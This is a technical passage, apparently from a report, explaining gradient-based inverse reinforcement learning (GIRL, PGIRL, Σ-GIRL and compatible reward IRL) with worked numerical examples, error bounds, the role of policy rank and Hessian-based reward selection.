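$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, Q^{\pi_\theta}(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ measures how a change in the parameters would make action $a$ more or less likely in state $s$. The change improves the policy if it makes actions with higher Q-values more likely.

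The calculation works only if the expert's actions vary. If they do not, Pirotta and Restelli propose making the expert act with some randomness, for example by adding Gaussian noise to its actions. The noise has to be added while the expert is acting, because adding it to a fitted policy afterwards does not add new outcomes to the log.

### From gradients to reward weights

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, as in Abbeel and Ng's method. Its policy gradient is then the same weighted sum of the features' gradients, and GIRL takes three steps:

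1. Clone the expert's policy to get an estimate $\hat\theta$ of its parameters.
2. For each feature $\phi_i$, estimate $g_i$, the policy gradient that the expert would have if that feature were the whole reward.
3. Choose the weights that bring the combined gradient closest to zero:

$$\min_{w}\ \Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{q} w_i\, g_i\Big\|_2^2 \qquad \text{subject to } w_i \ge 0,\ \ \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

The constraints restrict the weights to the simplex, which excludes the all-zero reward and fixes the scale. They also require the designer to know each feature's sign in advance. If no weights bring the gradient to zero, GIRL returns the reward under which the expert would have the least reason to change its parameters.

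For the second step, the learner can use standard estimators from forward reinforcement learning. REINFORCE averages the trajectory formula directly. G(PO)MDP pairs each reward only with the actions up to and including its time step, since later actions cannot have influenced it. Both estimators improve greatly with a baseline, a number subtracted from the reward before averaging. A constant baseline can remove much of the noise without changing the expected gradient, because $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the expert's actions.

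For example, suppose an expert picks one of two commands with equal probability and earns −100 after the first and −101 after the second. If the parameter is the log-odds of the first command, the derivative of the log-probability is 0.5 for the first and −0.5 for the second. Multiplying each return by its derivative gives −50 and 50.5. These average to the correct gradient, 0.25, but in a short log, a few extra cases of either command move the average far from 0.25. Subtracting a baseline of −100.5 from each return makes both products 0.25.

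### A one-step example

A controller starts at a distance $s$ from its target and makes one correction $a$, which takes it to $s+a$. The expert's corrections average $ks$, with some random spread around that. The reward is $-w_1(s+a)^2 - w_2a^2$, so it penalises both the remaining error and the effort. The spread adds a term that does not depend on $k$, and the rest of the expected return is

$$J = -\big(w_1(1+k)^2 + w_2k^2\big)\,\mathbb{E}[s^2] + \text{constant}.$$

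Setting its derivative with respect to $k$ to zero gives

$$w_1(1+k) + w_2k = 0.$$

If the recordings show that $k = -0.8$, then $0.2\,w_1 = 0.8\,w_2$, and the weights that sum to 1 are (0.8, 0.2). This expert removes 80% of the error, so its reward must weight error four times as heavily as effort.

GIRL reaches this result without knowing that the next state is $s+a$, because the log records the next states. The table shows three corrections starting from $s = 1$, where the expert aims for −0.8 but sometimes misses.

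| Correction | Next state | Error feature | Effort feature | Reward with weights (0.8, 0.2) | Reward with weights (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.17 | −0.41 |
| −0.8 | 0.2 | −0.04 | −0.64 | −0.16 | −0.34 |
| −0.7 | 0.3 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.17 | −0.29 |

Weakening the correction from −0.9 to −0.7 lowers the error feature by 0.08 and raises the effort feature by 0.32. Dividing by the change of 0.2 gives gradients of −0.4 and 1.6, which cancel only if the error feature has four times the weight of the effort feature. With equal weights, the weaker correction gets a higher reward, so an expert with that reward would have corrected less.

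### The linear case as a null space

If the gradients are exact, no search is needed. Put them side by side as the columns of a matrix $D$, with one row for each of the $d$ policy parameters. The weights then have to satisfy

$$D\,w = 0,$$

which means that they lie in the null space of $D$, the set of vectors that $D$ sends to zero. In the one-step example, $D = (-0.4\;\; 1.6)$. Its null space consists of the multiples of (4, 1), and scaling these to sum to 1 gives (0.8, 0.2) again. Pirotta and Restelli call this version Plane GIRL, or PGIRL. Once it has the gradients, it needs on the order of $q^2d + q^3$ operations for $q$ features.

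The name comes from geometry. Each feature has its own return, and an expert who is optimal for some positive weighting cannot raise all of these returns at once. The expert is therefore on the Pareto frontier, the set of trade-offs where raising one return lowers another. The gradients determine the plane tangent to the frontier at the expert's position, and the weight vector is perpendicular to that plane.

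PGIRL gives a single answer only if the null space has exactly one dimension. Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues (2020) point out in *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions* that, because of estimation errors, the estimated $D$ may have full rank even when the true $D$ does not. The null space then has dimension zero, and no weights solve the equation exactly. GIRL minimises the norm instead, and their extension, Σ-GIRL, also models how uncertain each gradient is.

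The null space can also be too large. If there are more features ($q$) than policy parameters ($d$), the null space has at least $q-d$ dimensions, and many rewards fit equally well. Pirotta and Restelli then need another criterion to choose among them. In their experiments, they favoured rewards that use only a few features.

A poor choice of features can produce a solution that doesn't depend on the expert's behavior. Suppose the docking robot has one feature for being away and one for being docked. It is always in one of those two states, so the two returns always add up to 10 and their gradients are opposites. Equal weights cancel the gradients whatever the robot does, and GIRL returns a constant reward. Including both a feature and its negative causes the same problem.

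Pirotta and Restelli recommend removing constant and linearly dependent features beforehand. This step should not remove every dependence among the gradients, because an optimal expert also creates one, and that dependence reveals the weights.

### How far off the weights can be

Pirotta and Restelli prove a bound on the error in PGIRL's weights, assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features. Let $\bar\varepsilon$ be the largest error in any feature's estimated gradient. Let $\bar\rho$ be the radius of the largest ball, of dimension $q-1$, that fits inside the shape whose corners are the estimated gradients. Then

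$$\|w_E - \hat w\|_2 \le \sqrt{2\left(1 - \sqrt{1 - (\bar\varepsilon/\bar\rho)^2}\right)} \qquad \text{if } \bar\varepsilon < \bar\rho.$$

In the one-step example, the shape is the line segment from −0.4 to 1.6, so $\bar\rho$ is 1. An error of 0.1 in the gradients gives a bound of about 0.1 on the error in the weights, and an error of 0.5 gives about 0.52. When $\bar\varepsilon$ reaches $\bar\rho$, the bound becomes $\sqrt 2$, the greatest distance between two points on the simplex, so it no longer rules out any weights.

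Accurate gradients are therefore not enough if the gradients are close together. This can happen when the expert rarely faces a real trade-off, so the demonstrations reveal little about how the expert would resolve one. Suppose the controller always starts near its target, so that the average of $s^2$ is 0.1 instead of 1. The gradients shrink to −0.04 and 0.16, $\bar\rho$ falls to 0.1, and an error of 0.1 makes the bound useless.

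### Tests on known rewards

Pirotta and Restelli first tested their method on linear-quadratic problems, in which a controller steers a linear system towards zero under quadratic penalties for distance and effort. They gave the program the expert's exact policy and checked whether it recovered the reward weights, using 20 random weight vectors and five datasets for each problem size.

The baseline mattered more than the amount of data. In two dimensions, REINFORCE and G(PO)MDP had a larger error without a baseline after 1,000 trajectories than with one after 10. Pirotta and Restelli dropped the versions without a baseline from the remaining accuracy tests, in 5, 10 and 20 dimensions. In those tests, the error fell steadily with more data, and the choice of estimator made no significant difference.

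PGIRL was also much faster than GIRL. These are average times in seconds for the five-dimensional problem, using REINFORCE with a baseline:

| Trajectories | PGIRL | GIRL |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.020 | 8.4 |
| 100 | 0.168 | 70.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.655 | 472.7 |

PGIRL estimates each feature's gradient once, while GIRL's optimiser could evaluate its objective up to 500 times. GIRL's running time grows with the number of trajectories, which suggests that it reprocessed the data at each evaluation. With a linear reward, it could store the feature gradients instead, so much of the gap in running time probably comes from the implementation. Unlike PGIRL, GIRL also accepts rewards that are not linear in their parameters.

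In practice, a learner has to clone the expert's policy first. Pirotta and Restelli tested this on a one-dimensional problem where the best policy is linear in the state. They fitted a linear policy, a cubic one and one built from five bell-shaped functions. For the linear and cubic policies, the error fell with more data. With the bell-shaped functions, REINFORCE and G(PO)MDP still did well, but the estimator eNAC did not improve even with 1,000 trajectories.

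The researchers compared the method with others on Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The expert took a random action 10% of the time. The other methods were SCIRL and CSI, both based on classification, along with a plain classifier and a method labelled REPS, apparently relative entropy IRL. The researchers trained a new policy on each recovered reward and counted the steps it took to reach the goal.

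PGIRL did best with very few samples and ranked in the middle with more. Its reward favoured approaching the goal slowly, which added a few steps. SCIRL and CSI had some advantage because they used heuristics to create samples for actions the expert had not taken.

It is hard to say how much of PGIRL's result came from the gradient test. The reward had 49 hand-tuned features, while the fitted policy had only three parameters per action, or nine with the usual three actions. The null space so had at least 40 dimensions, and the choice of reward must have depended heavily on the preference for few features.

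Ramponi, Likmeta, Restelli and colleagues later ran a test with the opposite balance. An agent had to cross a continuous grid while avoiding its border. The reward had three features, and the policy was built from a 9-by-9 array of radial functions. GIRL recovered good weights, and Σ-GIRL did better. Relative entropy IRL and CSI did much worse than both.

*Learning to drive via Apprenticeship Learning and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies GIRL's objective to driving. Other recent work, such as *BiCQL-ML* (2025), avoids explicit policy optimisation differently. *BiCQL-ML* learns a Q-function from fixed data and adjusts the reward to make the expert's actions more likely under it.

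### What a zero gradient leaves open

A function's gradient is zero at its minima and saddle points as well as at its maxima. In *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli therefore call a zero gradient necessary but not sufficient for optimality, and add a test of curvature. Suppose the designer in the one-step example forgets the minus signs and enters the features as $(s+a)^2$ and $a^2$. Both gradients change sign, so their sum under the weights (0.8, 0.2) is still zero, but $k = -0.8$ now gives the lowest expected reward instead of the highest.

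Curvature can't show that a policy is globally optimal, because a peak may be only local. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) gives an example with two states, left and right. Staying on the left carries a penalty of 1 per step, staying on the right carries none, and moving either way carries a penalty of 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total penalty is 10 for staying left forever and 2 for moving right once and staying there. If the policy must choose "right" with the same probability in both states, however, an agent that always chooses "left" gains nothing from a small change, because an occasional move right is almost always followed by a penalized move back. A local test would therefore accept this agent as an expert.

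Bhandari and Russo also show when this cannot happen. The main condition is that one step of improvement to any policy in the family gives another policy in the family. Linear policies in linear-quadratic problems meet this condition. Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, had already proved that every point with zero gradient is optimal in these problems, provided the starting states vary in every direction. Pirotta and Restelli's tests with linear policies therefore could not expose this weakness.

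The policy family must also contain the expert's policy. Suppose the controller corrects 90% of each positive error and 70% of each negative one, because its reward penalizes positive errors more. If both kinds are equally common and equally large, a clone with a single $k$ learns $k = -0.8$. GIRL then returns (0.8, 0.2) with a gradient of zero, so the result gives no sign that the asymmetry has been lost.

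The expert's own randomness can also make the test reject the true reward. Suppose the docking robot starts away from the dock and gives the right command with probability $p$ in both places. Its return for being docked is $9p$, and the derivative with respect to the log-odds of a right command is $9p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.9$ this is 0.81, so the true reward is not compatible, because the robot would get a higher return by making fewer mistakes. A Gaussian policy with a fixed spread avoids this problem, since the amount of noise is not one of its parameters.

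At $p = 0.999$ the derivative is only 0.009. If the reward is instead for being away, the derivative is −0.009, so two opposite rewards are both nearly compatible, and a small estimation error could hide the difference. This happens because policies of this kind barely respond to their parameters when they are close to certain, as Bhandari and Russo describe.

A clearly nonzero gradient can be useful if the agent is still learning. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020) assume that such an agent moves its parameters along its policy gradient, and look for the reward that best explains the recorded moves. If the one-step controller starts at $k = -0.5$ with $s = 1$, the two gradients are −1 and 1. A move to −0.56 with a step size of 0.1 implies that $w_2 - w_1 = -0.6$, so weights that sum to 1 must again be (0.8, 0.2). Observing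 more steps does not remove the bias from errors in the estimated gradients.

GIRL still needs a person to write the list of features. Metelli and colleagues tried both squares and absolute values when they ran it on a linear-quadratic problem. With the wrong list, GIRL can recover a reward that doesn't distinguish the expert from other controllers. In the one-step example, with features $-|s+a|$ and $-|a|$ and little noise, the gradients at $s = 1$ are −1 and 1, so GIRL returns equal weights and a gradient of zero. But $|s+a| + |a|$ equals 1 for every correction between −1 and 0, so the recovered reward fits the expert perfectly but fits a controller that does nothing just as well.

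## How can reward features be built from the demonstrations themselves?

Compatible reward inverse reinforcement learning (CR-IRL), the method of Metelli and colleagues, constructs reward features instead of requiring a hand-written list. It finds them by solving the same zero-gradient condition that GIRL uses to choose weights for given features. Its inputs are the demonstrations and a family of policies $\pi_\theta$ in which to fit the expert.

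The method first finds all the Q-functions that make the expert's policy gradient zero, then converts them into rewards, and finally uses curvature to pick one. *On the use of the policy gradient and Hessian* (Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli, 2020), a later journal article, keeps the same three phases.

### Phase 1: finding the compatible Q-functions

The learner first clones the expert. If the family contains the expert's policy, the clone converges to that policy as the data grow. Otherwise, it converges to the member of the family closest to the expert in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. From here on, $\pi_\theta$ means the clone.

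Let $d(s)$ be the expected number of visits to state $s$, with later visits discounted. Sutton and colleagues' formula for the policy gradient then becomes a sum over state-action pairs:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_{s,a} d(s)\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\;Q(s,a).$$

Statisticians call $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ the score. It has one component for each policy parameter, and each component is a function of state and action, just as $Q$ is. For two such functions, define the inner product

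$$\langle f,g\rangle = \sum_{s,a} d(s)\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,f(s,a)\,g(s,a),$$

which gives more weight to pairs that the expert visits often. The gradient is zero exactly when the inner product of $Q$ with every component of the score is zero. In geometric terms, $Q$ is orthogonal to the score.

The unknowns are now the values of $Q$ at the recorded pairs. Suppose the log contains $n$ distinct pairs and the policy has $k$ parameters. Put the scores in a matrix $G$ with $n$ rows and $k$ columns, and the visit weights on the diagonal of an $n \times n$ matrix $D$. A candidate $\phi$, which is a list of $n$ numbers, is compatible if

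$$G^{\top} D\,\phi = 0.$$

This is $k$ linear equations in $n$ unknowns, and there are usually far more pairs than parameters, so many solutions exist. The solutions form the null space of $G^\top D$. Metelli and colleagues find it by singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into perpendicular directions and gives each one a strength, called its singular value. The directions with a singular value of zero span the null space. Each of them is a compatible Q-feature, and any weighted sum of them also makes the gradient zero.

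Every function $\phi$ of state and action is the Q-function of some reward, so the learner doesn't have to check that a solution could be a Q-function in this environment. The reward is $\phi(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(s',a')]$, where the expectation is over the next state and the expert's next action.

The only quantity still missing is $d(s)$, which the learner estimates from the $N$ demonstrations:

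$$\hat d(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}(s_{i,t}=s).$$

If a state appears only at steps 0 and 2 of one of two demonstrations, its average discounted count with a discount of 0.9 is (1 + 0.81)/2 = 0.905. The learner multiplies this count by the clone's action probabilities to get the weights in $D$. Metelli and colleagues point out that the clone already supplies these probabilities, so the learner only needs to count states, although it could count state-action pairs directly.

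Sutton and colleagues had used the same geometry for forward learning. They showed that replacing the Q-function with its best approximation by a weighted sum of score components leaves the policy gradient unchanged. The part of the Q-function that this approximation leaves out therefore has no effect on the gradient, and CR-IRL builds its features from that part. One reviewer of the paper by Metelli and colleagues described it as extending Sutton's theorem to IRL.

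### Phase 2: turning Q-functions into rewards

Converting each Q-feature into a reward by the formula above, $\phi(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(s',a')]$, requires the environment's transition probabilities. A learner without a model of the environment would have to estimate them from demonstrations that cover only a small part of the state space.

Metelli and colleagues avoid this with potential-based shaping, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged. If the potential is the expert's own value function, the shaped reward is

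$$r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] - V(s) = Q(s,a) - V(s) = A(s,a).$$

The transition probabilities appear only inside $r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$, which is the Q-function, and phase 1 has already supplied candidates for that. Hwang, Lee and Hwang (2019), in *Option Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write out the subtraction as a sum. For a feature $\phi$ it gives

$$\psi(s,a) = \phi(s,a) - \sum_{a'}\pi_\theta(a'\mid s)\,\phi(s,a').$$

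To compute a reward feature, then, the learner takes a Q-feature and subtracts its average over the clone's actions in each state.

The result is still compatible. Each $\psi$ averages to zero over the expert's actions in every state, so with $\psi$ as the reward, the expert's value is zero everywhere and its Q-function is $\psi$ itself. Subtracting a function of state from $\phi$ does not change the gradient, because the score also averages to zero in every state.

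In slides on the method, Metelli and colleagues say this choice lets a forward learner use a smaller discount factor, because the advantage already includes an action's long-term consequences. They also consider advantages more transferable than Q-functions, although advantages still depend on the original environment's transitions.

The subtraction destroys the orthogonality of the features, so the program runs a second singular value decomposition to restore it. This decomposition also reduces the number of features. A Q-feature that depends only on the state equals its average, so it becomes zero after the subtraction.

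### A worked example with three actions

For example, in a problem with one state and one decision, an expert might have three actions, $x = -1, 0, 1$, and a policy proportional to $e^{\theta x}$ with $\theta = \ln 2$. The action probabilities are then 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. The average of $x$ is 3/7, so the score of each action is $x - 3/7$.

| Action | $x$ | Probability | Score | Probability × score | Reward feature |
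|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1 | 1/7 | −10/7 | −10/49 | −4 |
| Middle | 0 | 2/7 | −3/7 | −6/49 | 4 |
| Third | 1 | 4/7 | 4/7 | 16/49 | −1 |

With a single decision, the Q-function is just the reward. Setting the gradient to zero gives $-10R_1 - 6R_2 + 16R_3 = 0$, or

$$5R_1 + 3R_2 = 8R_3.$$

The solutions form a plane, spanned by the constant reward (1, 1, 1) and by (−4, 4, −1). Phase 2 turns the constant reward into zero. It leaves (−4, 4, −1) unchanged, because that vector's average under the policy is already (−4 + 8 − 4)/7 = 0. CR-IRL therefore has a single reward feature, and phase 3 can determine only its sign.

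This reward is highest for the middle action, although the expert takes the third action twice as often. With the sign reversed, the reward is highest for the first action, which the expert takes least often.

The clone is exact here, so poor imitation is not to blame. Write $u = e^\theta$. The expected reward of a policy in the family is

$$J = \frac{-4 + 4u - u^2}{1+u+u^2} = -\frac{(u-2)^2}{1+u+u^2},$$

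which is highest at $u = 2$, the expert's own value. No policy in the family does better than the expert. To choose the middle action more often, such a policy would have to lower $u$, and that would raise the probability of the first action, which costs the most. But a learner that can use any policy would always take the middle action and earn 4 each time, while the expert averages 0.

The reward (−1, 0, 1) expresses the more natural assumption that the expert likes the third action best and sometimes slips. This reward is not compatible, since $5R_1 + 3R_2$ is −5 and $8R_3$ is 8. Under it, the expert would gain by raising $\theta$ and slipping less. The noisy docking robot had the same problem.

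Metelli and colleagues argue that CR-IRL doesn't need the usual distinction between optimal and suboptimal experts, because the space it generates always includes rewards that make the cloned policy optimal. That is true, but the method then has to treat the expert's mistakes as preferences, and in this example the resulting reward ranks the actions differently from the expert's own choices.

### Rewards outside the recorded pairs

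Phases 1 and 2 assign numbers only to recorded pairs. A forward learner will try other actions, so it needs rewards for those too. In a finite problem, Metelli and colleagues suggest giving every unrecorded pair a low reward. In their test with a simulated taxi, they used the lowest reward among the recorded pairs.

In a continuous space, almost every pair a learner meets will be new. Metelli and colleagues first treat the recorded pairs as if they were a finite problem and then interpolate between them. The value of a feature at a new pair is a weighted average of its values at the $m$ nearest recorded pairs, with weights given by a Gaussian kernel:

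$$K = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|s-s'\|^2}{2\sigma_S^2} - \frac{\|a-a'\|^2}{2\sigma_A^2}\Big).$$

The bandwidths $\sigma_S$ and $\sigma_A$ set how quickly a recorded pair loses influence as its state or action becomes less similar to the new pair's. The log will seldom contain two actions from exactly the same state, so Phase 2 needs feature values for actions the expert didn't take in a given state. The same interpolation can supply them.

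The one-step controller's log has corrections of −0.9, −0.8 and −0.7 from $s = 1$, and the clone's actions are centred on −0.8 with a fixed spread. If the three corrections have equal weight, the zero gradient requires equal Q-values at −0.9 and −0.7. Apart from constants, the only feature is (−1, 2, −1), which peaks at the expert's aim of −0.8. The table gives interpolated values for new corrections from the same state, using the two nearest neighbours and an action bandwidth of 0.1.

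| New correction | Nearest recorded corrections | Interpolated reward |
|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | −0.7 and −0.8, equally close | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | −0.7 (92% of the weight) and −0.8 | −0.77 |
| 5 | −0.7 (almost all the weight) | −1 |

A correction of 5 sends the controller far past its target, yet it gets the same reward as a correction of −0.7. The weights always add up to 1, so the formula uses the nearest recorded value no matter how far away it is. Metelli and colleagues acknowledge that the interpolated reward is unreliable far from the data.

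They add a penalty that grows with distance from the recorded data. For pairs outside the log, they rescale the interpolated reward to lie between 0 and 1 and average it with a measure of closeness. To compute the closeness, they add up the kernel values of the five nearest recorded pairs and divide by the largest such total in the log. The closeness falls to zero far from the data. In their tests on a linear-quadratic problem, learning new policies was slow and erratic without the penalty.

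The penalty is based on the assumption that actions the expert didn't take are probably bad. It is not derived from the gradient condition or from any evidence in the log about those actions. The assumption is reasonable for a competent expert, but the penalty moves the reward towards the trivial one that gives 0 to observed actions and −1 to all others.

The size of the log is another practical limit. The second singular value decomposition takes on the order of $n^3$ operations for $n$ recorded pairs. With 2,000 pairs, that is about 8 billion operations, which is feasible on an ordinary computer. With 200,000 pairs, the matrix alone could have 40 billion entries and fill 320 gigabytes. Another of the paper's reviewers raised this concern and asked whether stochastic gradient descent, which processes a little data at a time, could replace the decomposition.

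### Features that people can read

A reward feature in CR-IRL is a column of numbers, one for each recorded state-action pair. Researchers can plot these numbers to study what the expert values, but the feature has no formula they can interpret.

Other methods build features that are easier to interpret. Like FIRL, a later Bayesian method combines yes-or-no properties that a person supplies. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) starts from polynomials, such as a position and its square. A learner that matches the expert's average on both also matches the mean and variance of the expert's position. The method then selects among the candidates using the correlation between a trajectory's probability and how much of each feature it collects. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) also starts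 from nonlinear functions of the states in the expert's trajectories and ends with a small number of features.

A weight on squared distance is easy to interpret, and the reward is defined everywhere without nearest neighbours. But the designer still has to choose a class of functions. Features that depend only on the state, for example, cannot represent the one-step controller's penalty on effort. In CR-IRL, the designer chooses a class of policies instead, which restricts the reward just as much.

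### How the policy class limits the rewards

Each policy parameter adds an equation that a compatible Q-function must satisfy. Metelli and colleagues argue from this that a richer policy class reveals more about the reward. If one class contains another, for example because it adds policy features, any reward that makes the gradient zero in the larger class also does so in the smaller one, but the reverse need not hold.

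Some parameters may duplicate others, so the number of parameters can overstate the number of useful equations. Metelli and colleagues define the policy rank as the number of independent directions in which the action probabilities can change:

$$\operatorname{rank}(\pi_\theta) = \dim\{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta\,\alpha : \alpha \in \mathbb{R}^k\}.$$

For a finite problem they prove that

$$\operatorname{rank}(\pi_\theta) \le \min\big(k,\; |S||A| - |S|\big),$$

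where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The rank cannot exceed $k$, because $k$ derivatives span at most $k$ dimensions. The other limit comes from the fact that the probabilities in each state add up to 1. If some rise, others must fall by the same total, and this removes one degree of freedom per state.

The rank can change with $\theta$, so it describes a particular policy and not the whole class. In the taxi test, the policy had 240 parameters, and its rank was 195 when the expert acted without added noise and 185 when 10% of the expert's actions were random. The taxi drives on a 5-by-5 grid, and with the passenger's position and destination there are about 500 states. With six actions in each state, the rank could be at most about 2,500, so the policy was far from fully flexible.

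In practice, someone must also decide which singular values count as zero. For the noiseless taxi expert, a clear gap separated the zero and non-zero values. With noise, the values fell off more smoothly, which makes the cut-off less certain.

Hwang and colleagues instead add equations by dividing a task into options, which are sub-policies with their own stopping rules. A small change to a stopping rule should not improve the expert's return either, so the gradient with respect to the stopping parameters must also be zero. Their method keeps only the Q-features in both null spaces and builds a separate reward for each option.

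### What happens under a fully flexible policy class

More policy parameters can rule out more rewards, but Metelli and colleagues warn that a very flexible policy can lead to overfitting, because the reward must then account for every detail of the clone. A simple policy encourages generalisation. Finite problems pose a more basic difficulty. The derivation that follows is this report's own, and it uses their construction and a standard formula for the gradient.

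Consider a softmax policy with a free parameter $\theta_{s,a}$ for every action in every state, so that $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is proportional to $e^{\theta_{s,a}}$. Such a policy can represent any set of non-zero action probabilities. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, give its gradient, which in the notation used here is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_{s,a}} = d(s)\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,A(s,a).$$

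$d(s)$ and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ are positive in every state the expert visits, so the gradient is zero only if every advantage $A(s,a)$ is zero, which means that all actions in a state have the same Q-value. Phase 1 returns only functions of the state, and phase 2 subtracts each one from itself, so no reward features remain.

In the three-action example, giving each action a free parameter requires $R_1 = R_2 = R_3$. This makes sense if the expert could have chosen any probabilities, because an expert who can always take the best action but still takes all three must be indifferent between them.

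A similar count works for any policy class. If the log covers every pair and the clone gives every action some probability, phase 1 finds $|S||A| - \operatorname{rank}(\pi_\theta)$ independent Q-features. Phase 2 removes the $|S|$ dimensions that depend only on the state, so

$$\text{number of reward features} = |S||A| - |S| - \operatorname{rank}(\pi_\theta).$$

This is the difference between the rank and its upper limit. In the taxi problem it would be about 2,300 if the log covered every pair. Metelli and colleagues advise against using more than $|S||A| - |S|$ parameters. In fact, the rank has to stay below that number, because no reward can be recovered at the limit.

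The docking robot has two states and two actions, so its upper limit is 2. Suppose it starts away from the dock and gives the right command 90% of the time in both places. With a separate parameter for each place, the rank is 2 and no reward features remain. If one parameter sets the probability for both places, the rank is 1 and one feature remains. Counting with discounting, the robot spends 1.9 steps away and 8.1 steps docked, so the zero gradient requires

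$$1.9\,\Delta_{\text{away}} + 8.1\,\Delta_{\text{docked}} = 0,$$

where $\Delta$ is the Q-value of the right command minus that of the wrong one. If the right command is better in one place, it has to be worse in the other. With the sign that makes the expert optimal within the family, the reward feature is:

| State | Command | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Away | Switch (right) | 0.81 |
| Away | Stay (wrong) | −7.29 |
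| Docked | Stay (right) | −0.19 |
| Docked | Switch (wrong) | 1.71 |

A robot that gives the right command with the same probability $p$ in both places has a return of $-90(p-0.9)^2$ under this reward, which is highest at $p = 0.9$. A robot that can set the two probabilities separately gets a higher return by always driving onto the dock and straight off again.

Choosing a policy class therefore means assuming what else the expert could have done. This assumption is reasonable when the expert really is limited to that class. For example, a thermostat with one adjustable setting has to respond by the same rule in every room. But if the researcher picked the class only because it was easy to fit, the reward may reflect limits that the expert never had.

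A reviewer of the paper asked what allows CR-IRL to improve on behavioural cloning. Phases 1 and 2 use only the clone, the visit frequencies and the policy class. Any information about the expert's aims that the reward features contain but the clone lacks must therefore come from the choice of policy class.

Large neural networks make the collapse more likely. If a network has more parameters than there are recorded pairs, and its scores at those pairs are linearly independent, the only solution to $G^\top D\phi = 0$ is $\phi = 0$. A designer can check for this by computing the rank of $G^\top D$ before looking at any reward.

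A program may still report features in such a case, because it treats very small singular values as zero. Suppose a fully flexible clone takes one action with probability 0.001 and splits the remaining probability equally between two others. Changing the Q-value of the rare action hardly affects the gradient, so a program with a high cut-off will report a feature that separates this action from the other two. The gradient condition doesn't determine the feature's sign, so the feature could either reward or penalize the rare action.

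## How is one reward chosen from the compatible ones, and how well does it train a learner?

The first two phases of CR-IRL produce a set of reward features, and any weighted sum of them makes the expert's policy gradient zero. Some of these sums put the expert at a maximum of the expected return, while others put it at a minimum or a saddle point. In the third phase, Metelli and colleagues use curvature to choose the weights, looking for the reward under which the expert's return falls fastest when its policy parameters change slightly. Ng and Russell's linear program similarly widened the gap between the expert's action and the next best one.

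### Curvature from the demonstrations

The policy Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the expected return with respect to the policy parameters. With $k$ parameters it has $k$ rows and $k$ columns. Where the gradient is zero, a small change $\delta$ in the parameters changes the return by about

$$\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta.$$

The eigenvalues of $H$ give the curvature along $k$ perpendicular directions. If they are all negative, every small change lowers the return, so the expert is at a local maximum. If they are all positive, the expert is at a local minimum, and if their signs are mixed, it is at a saddle point.

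The learner can estimate the Hessian from the log, for the same reason that it can estimate the gradient. Differentiating the sum over trajectories twice gives

$$\nabla^2_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)^\top + \nabla^2_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\big)\,R(\tau)\Big].$$

The transition probabilities again drop out. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, its Hessian is the sum of the features' Hessians with the same weights, $H(w) = \sum_i w_i H_i$, where $H_i$ is the Hessian with feature $i$ as the whole reward. The learner therefore estimates one Hessian per feature and can then evaluate any set of weights.

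The three-action example has one parameter, so its Hessian is a single number. The second derivative of $\log \pi_\theta$ is −26/49 for every action. Adding the squared scores gives 74/49, −17/49 and −10/49. With the reward feature (−4, 4, −1), the second derivative of the return is

$$\frac17\cdot\frac{74}{49}\cdot(-4) + \frac27\cdot\Big(-\frac{17}{49}\Big)\cdot 4 + \frac47\cdot\Big(-\frac{10}{49}\Big)\cdot(-1) = -\frac{392}{343} \approx -1.14.$$

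This is negative, so the expert is at a maximum. The opposite reward, (4, −4, 1), gives +392/343 and makes the expert the worst policy in its neighbourhood. The curvature therefore determines the reward's sign, which the gradient left undetermined.

### Three ways to choose the weights

With more than one parameter, the return may fall steeply in one direction and gently in another, so "fastest" needs a definition. Metelli and colleagues consider three. The first makes the flattest direction as steep as possible by minimising the largest eigenvalue:

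$$\min_{w}\ \lambda_{\max}\big(H(w)\big) \qquad \text{subject to } \|w\|_2 \le 1,\ \ H(w) \prec 0.$$

Without the limit on the length of $w$, a learner could make any maximum sharper by multiplying the reward by a large number. The condition $H(w) \prec 0$ means that every eigenvalue of $H(w)$ is negative, and this kind of constraint makes the problem a semidefinite program. Standard solvers exist for such programs, but the computation becomes very heavy even with a modest number of policy parameters.

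This criterion also fails if some parameter has no effect on the return. One eigenvalue is then zero whatever the weights, so no reward satisfies the condition. Relaxing the condition to allow zeros doesn't help, because all the acceptable rewards then tie at zero. The taxi policy had such redundant parameters, so Metelli and colleagues could not use the criterion there.

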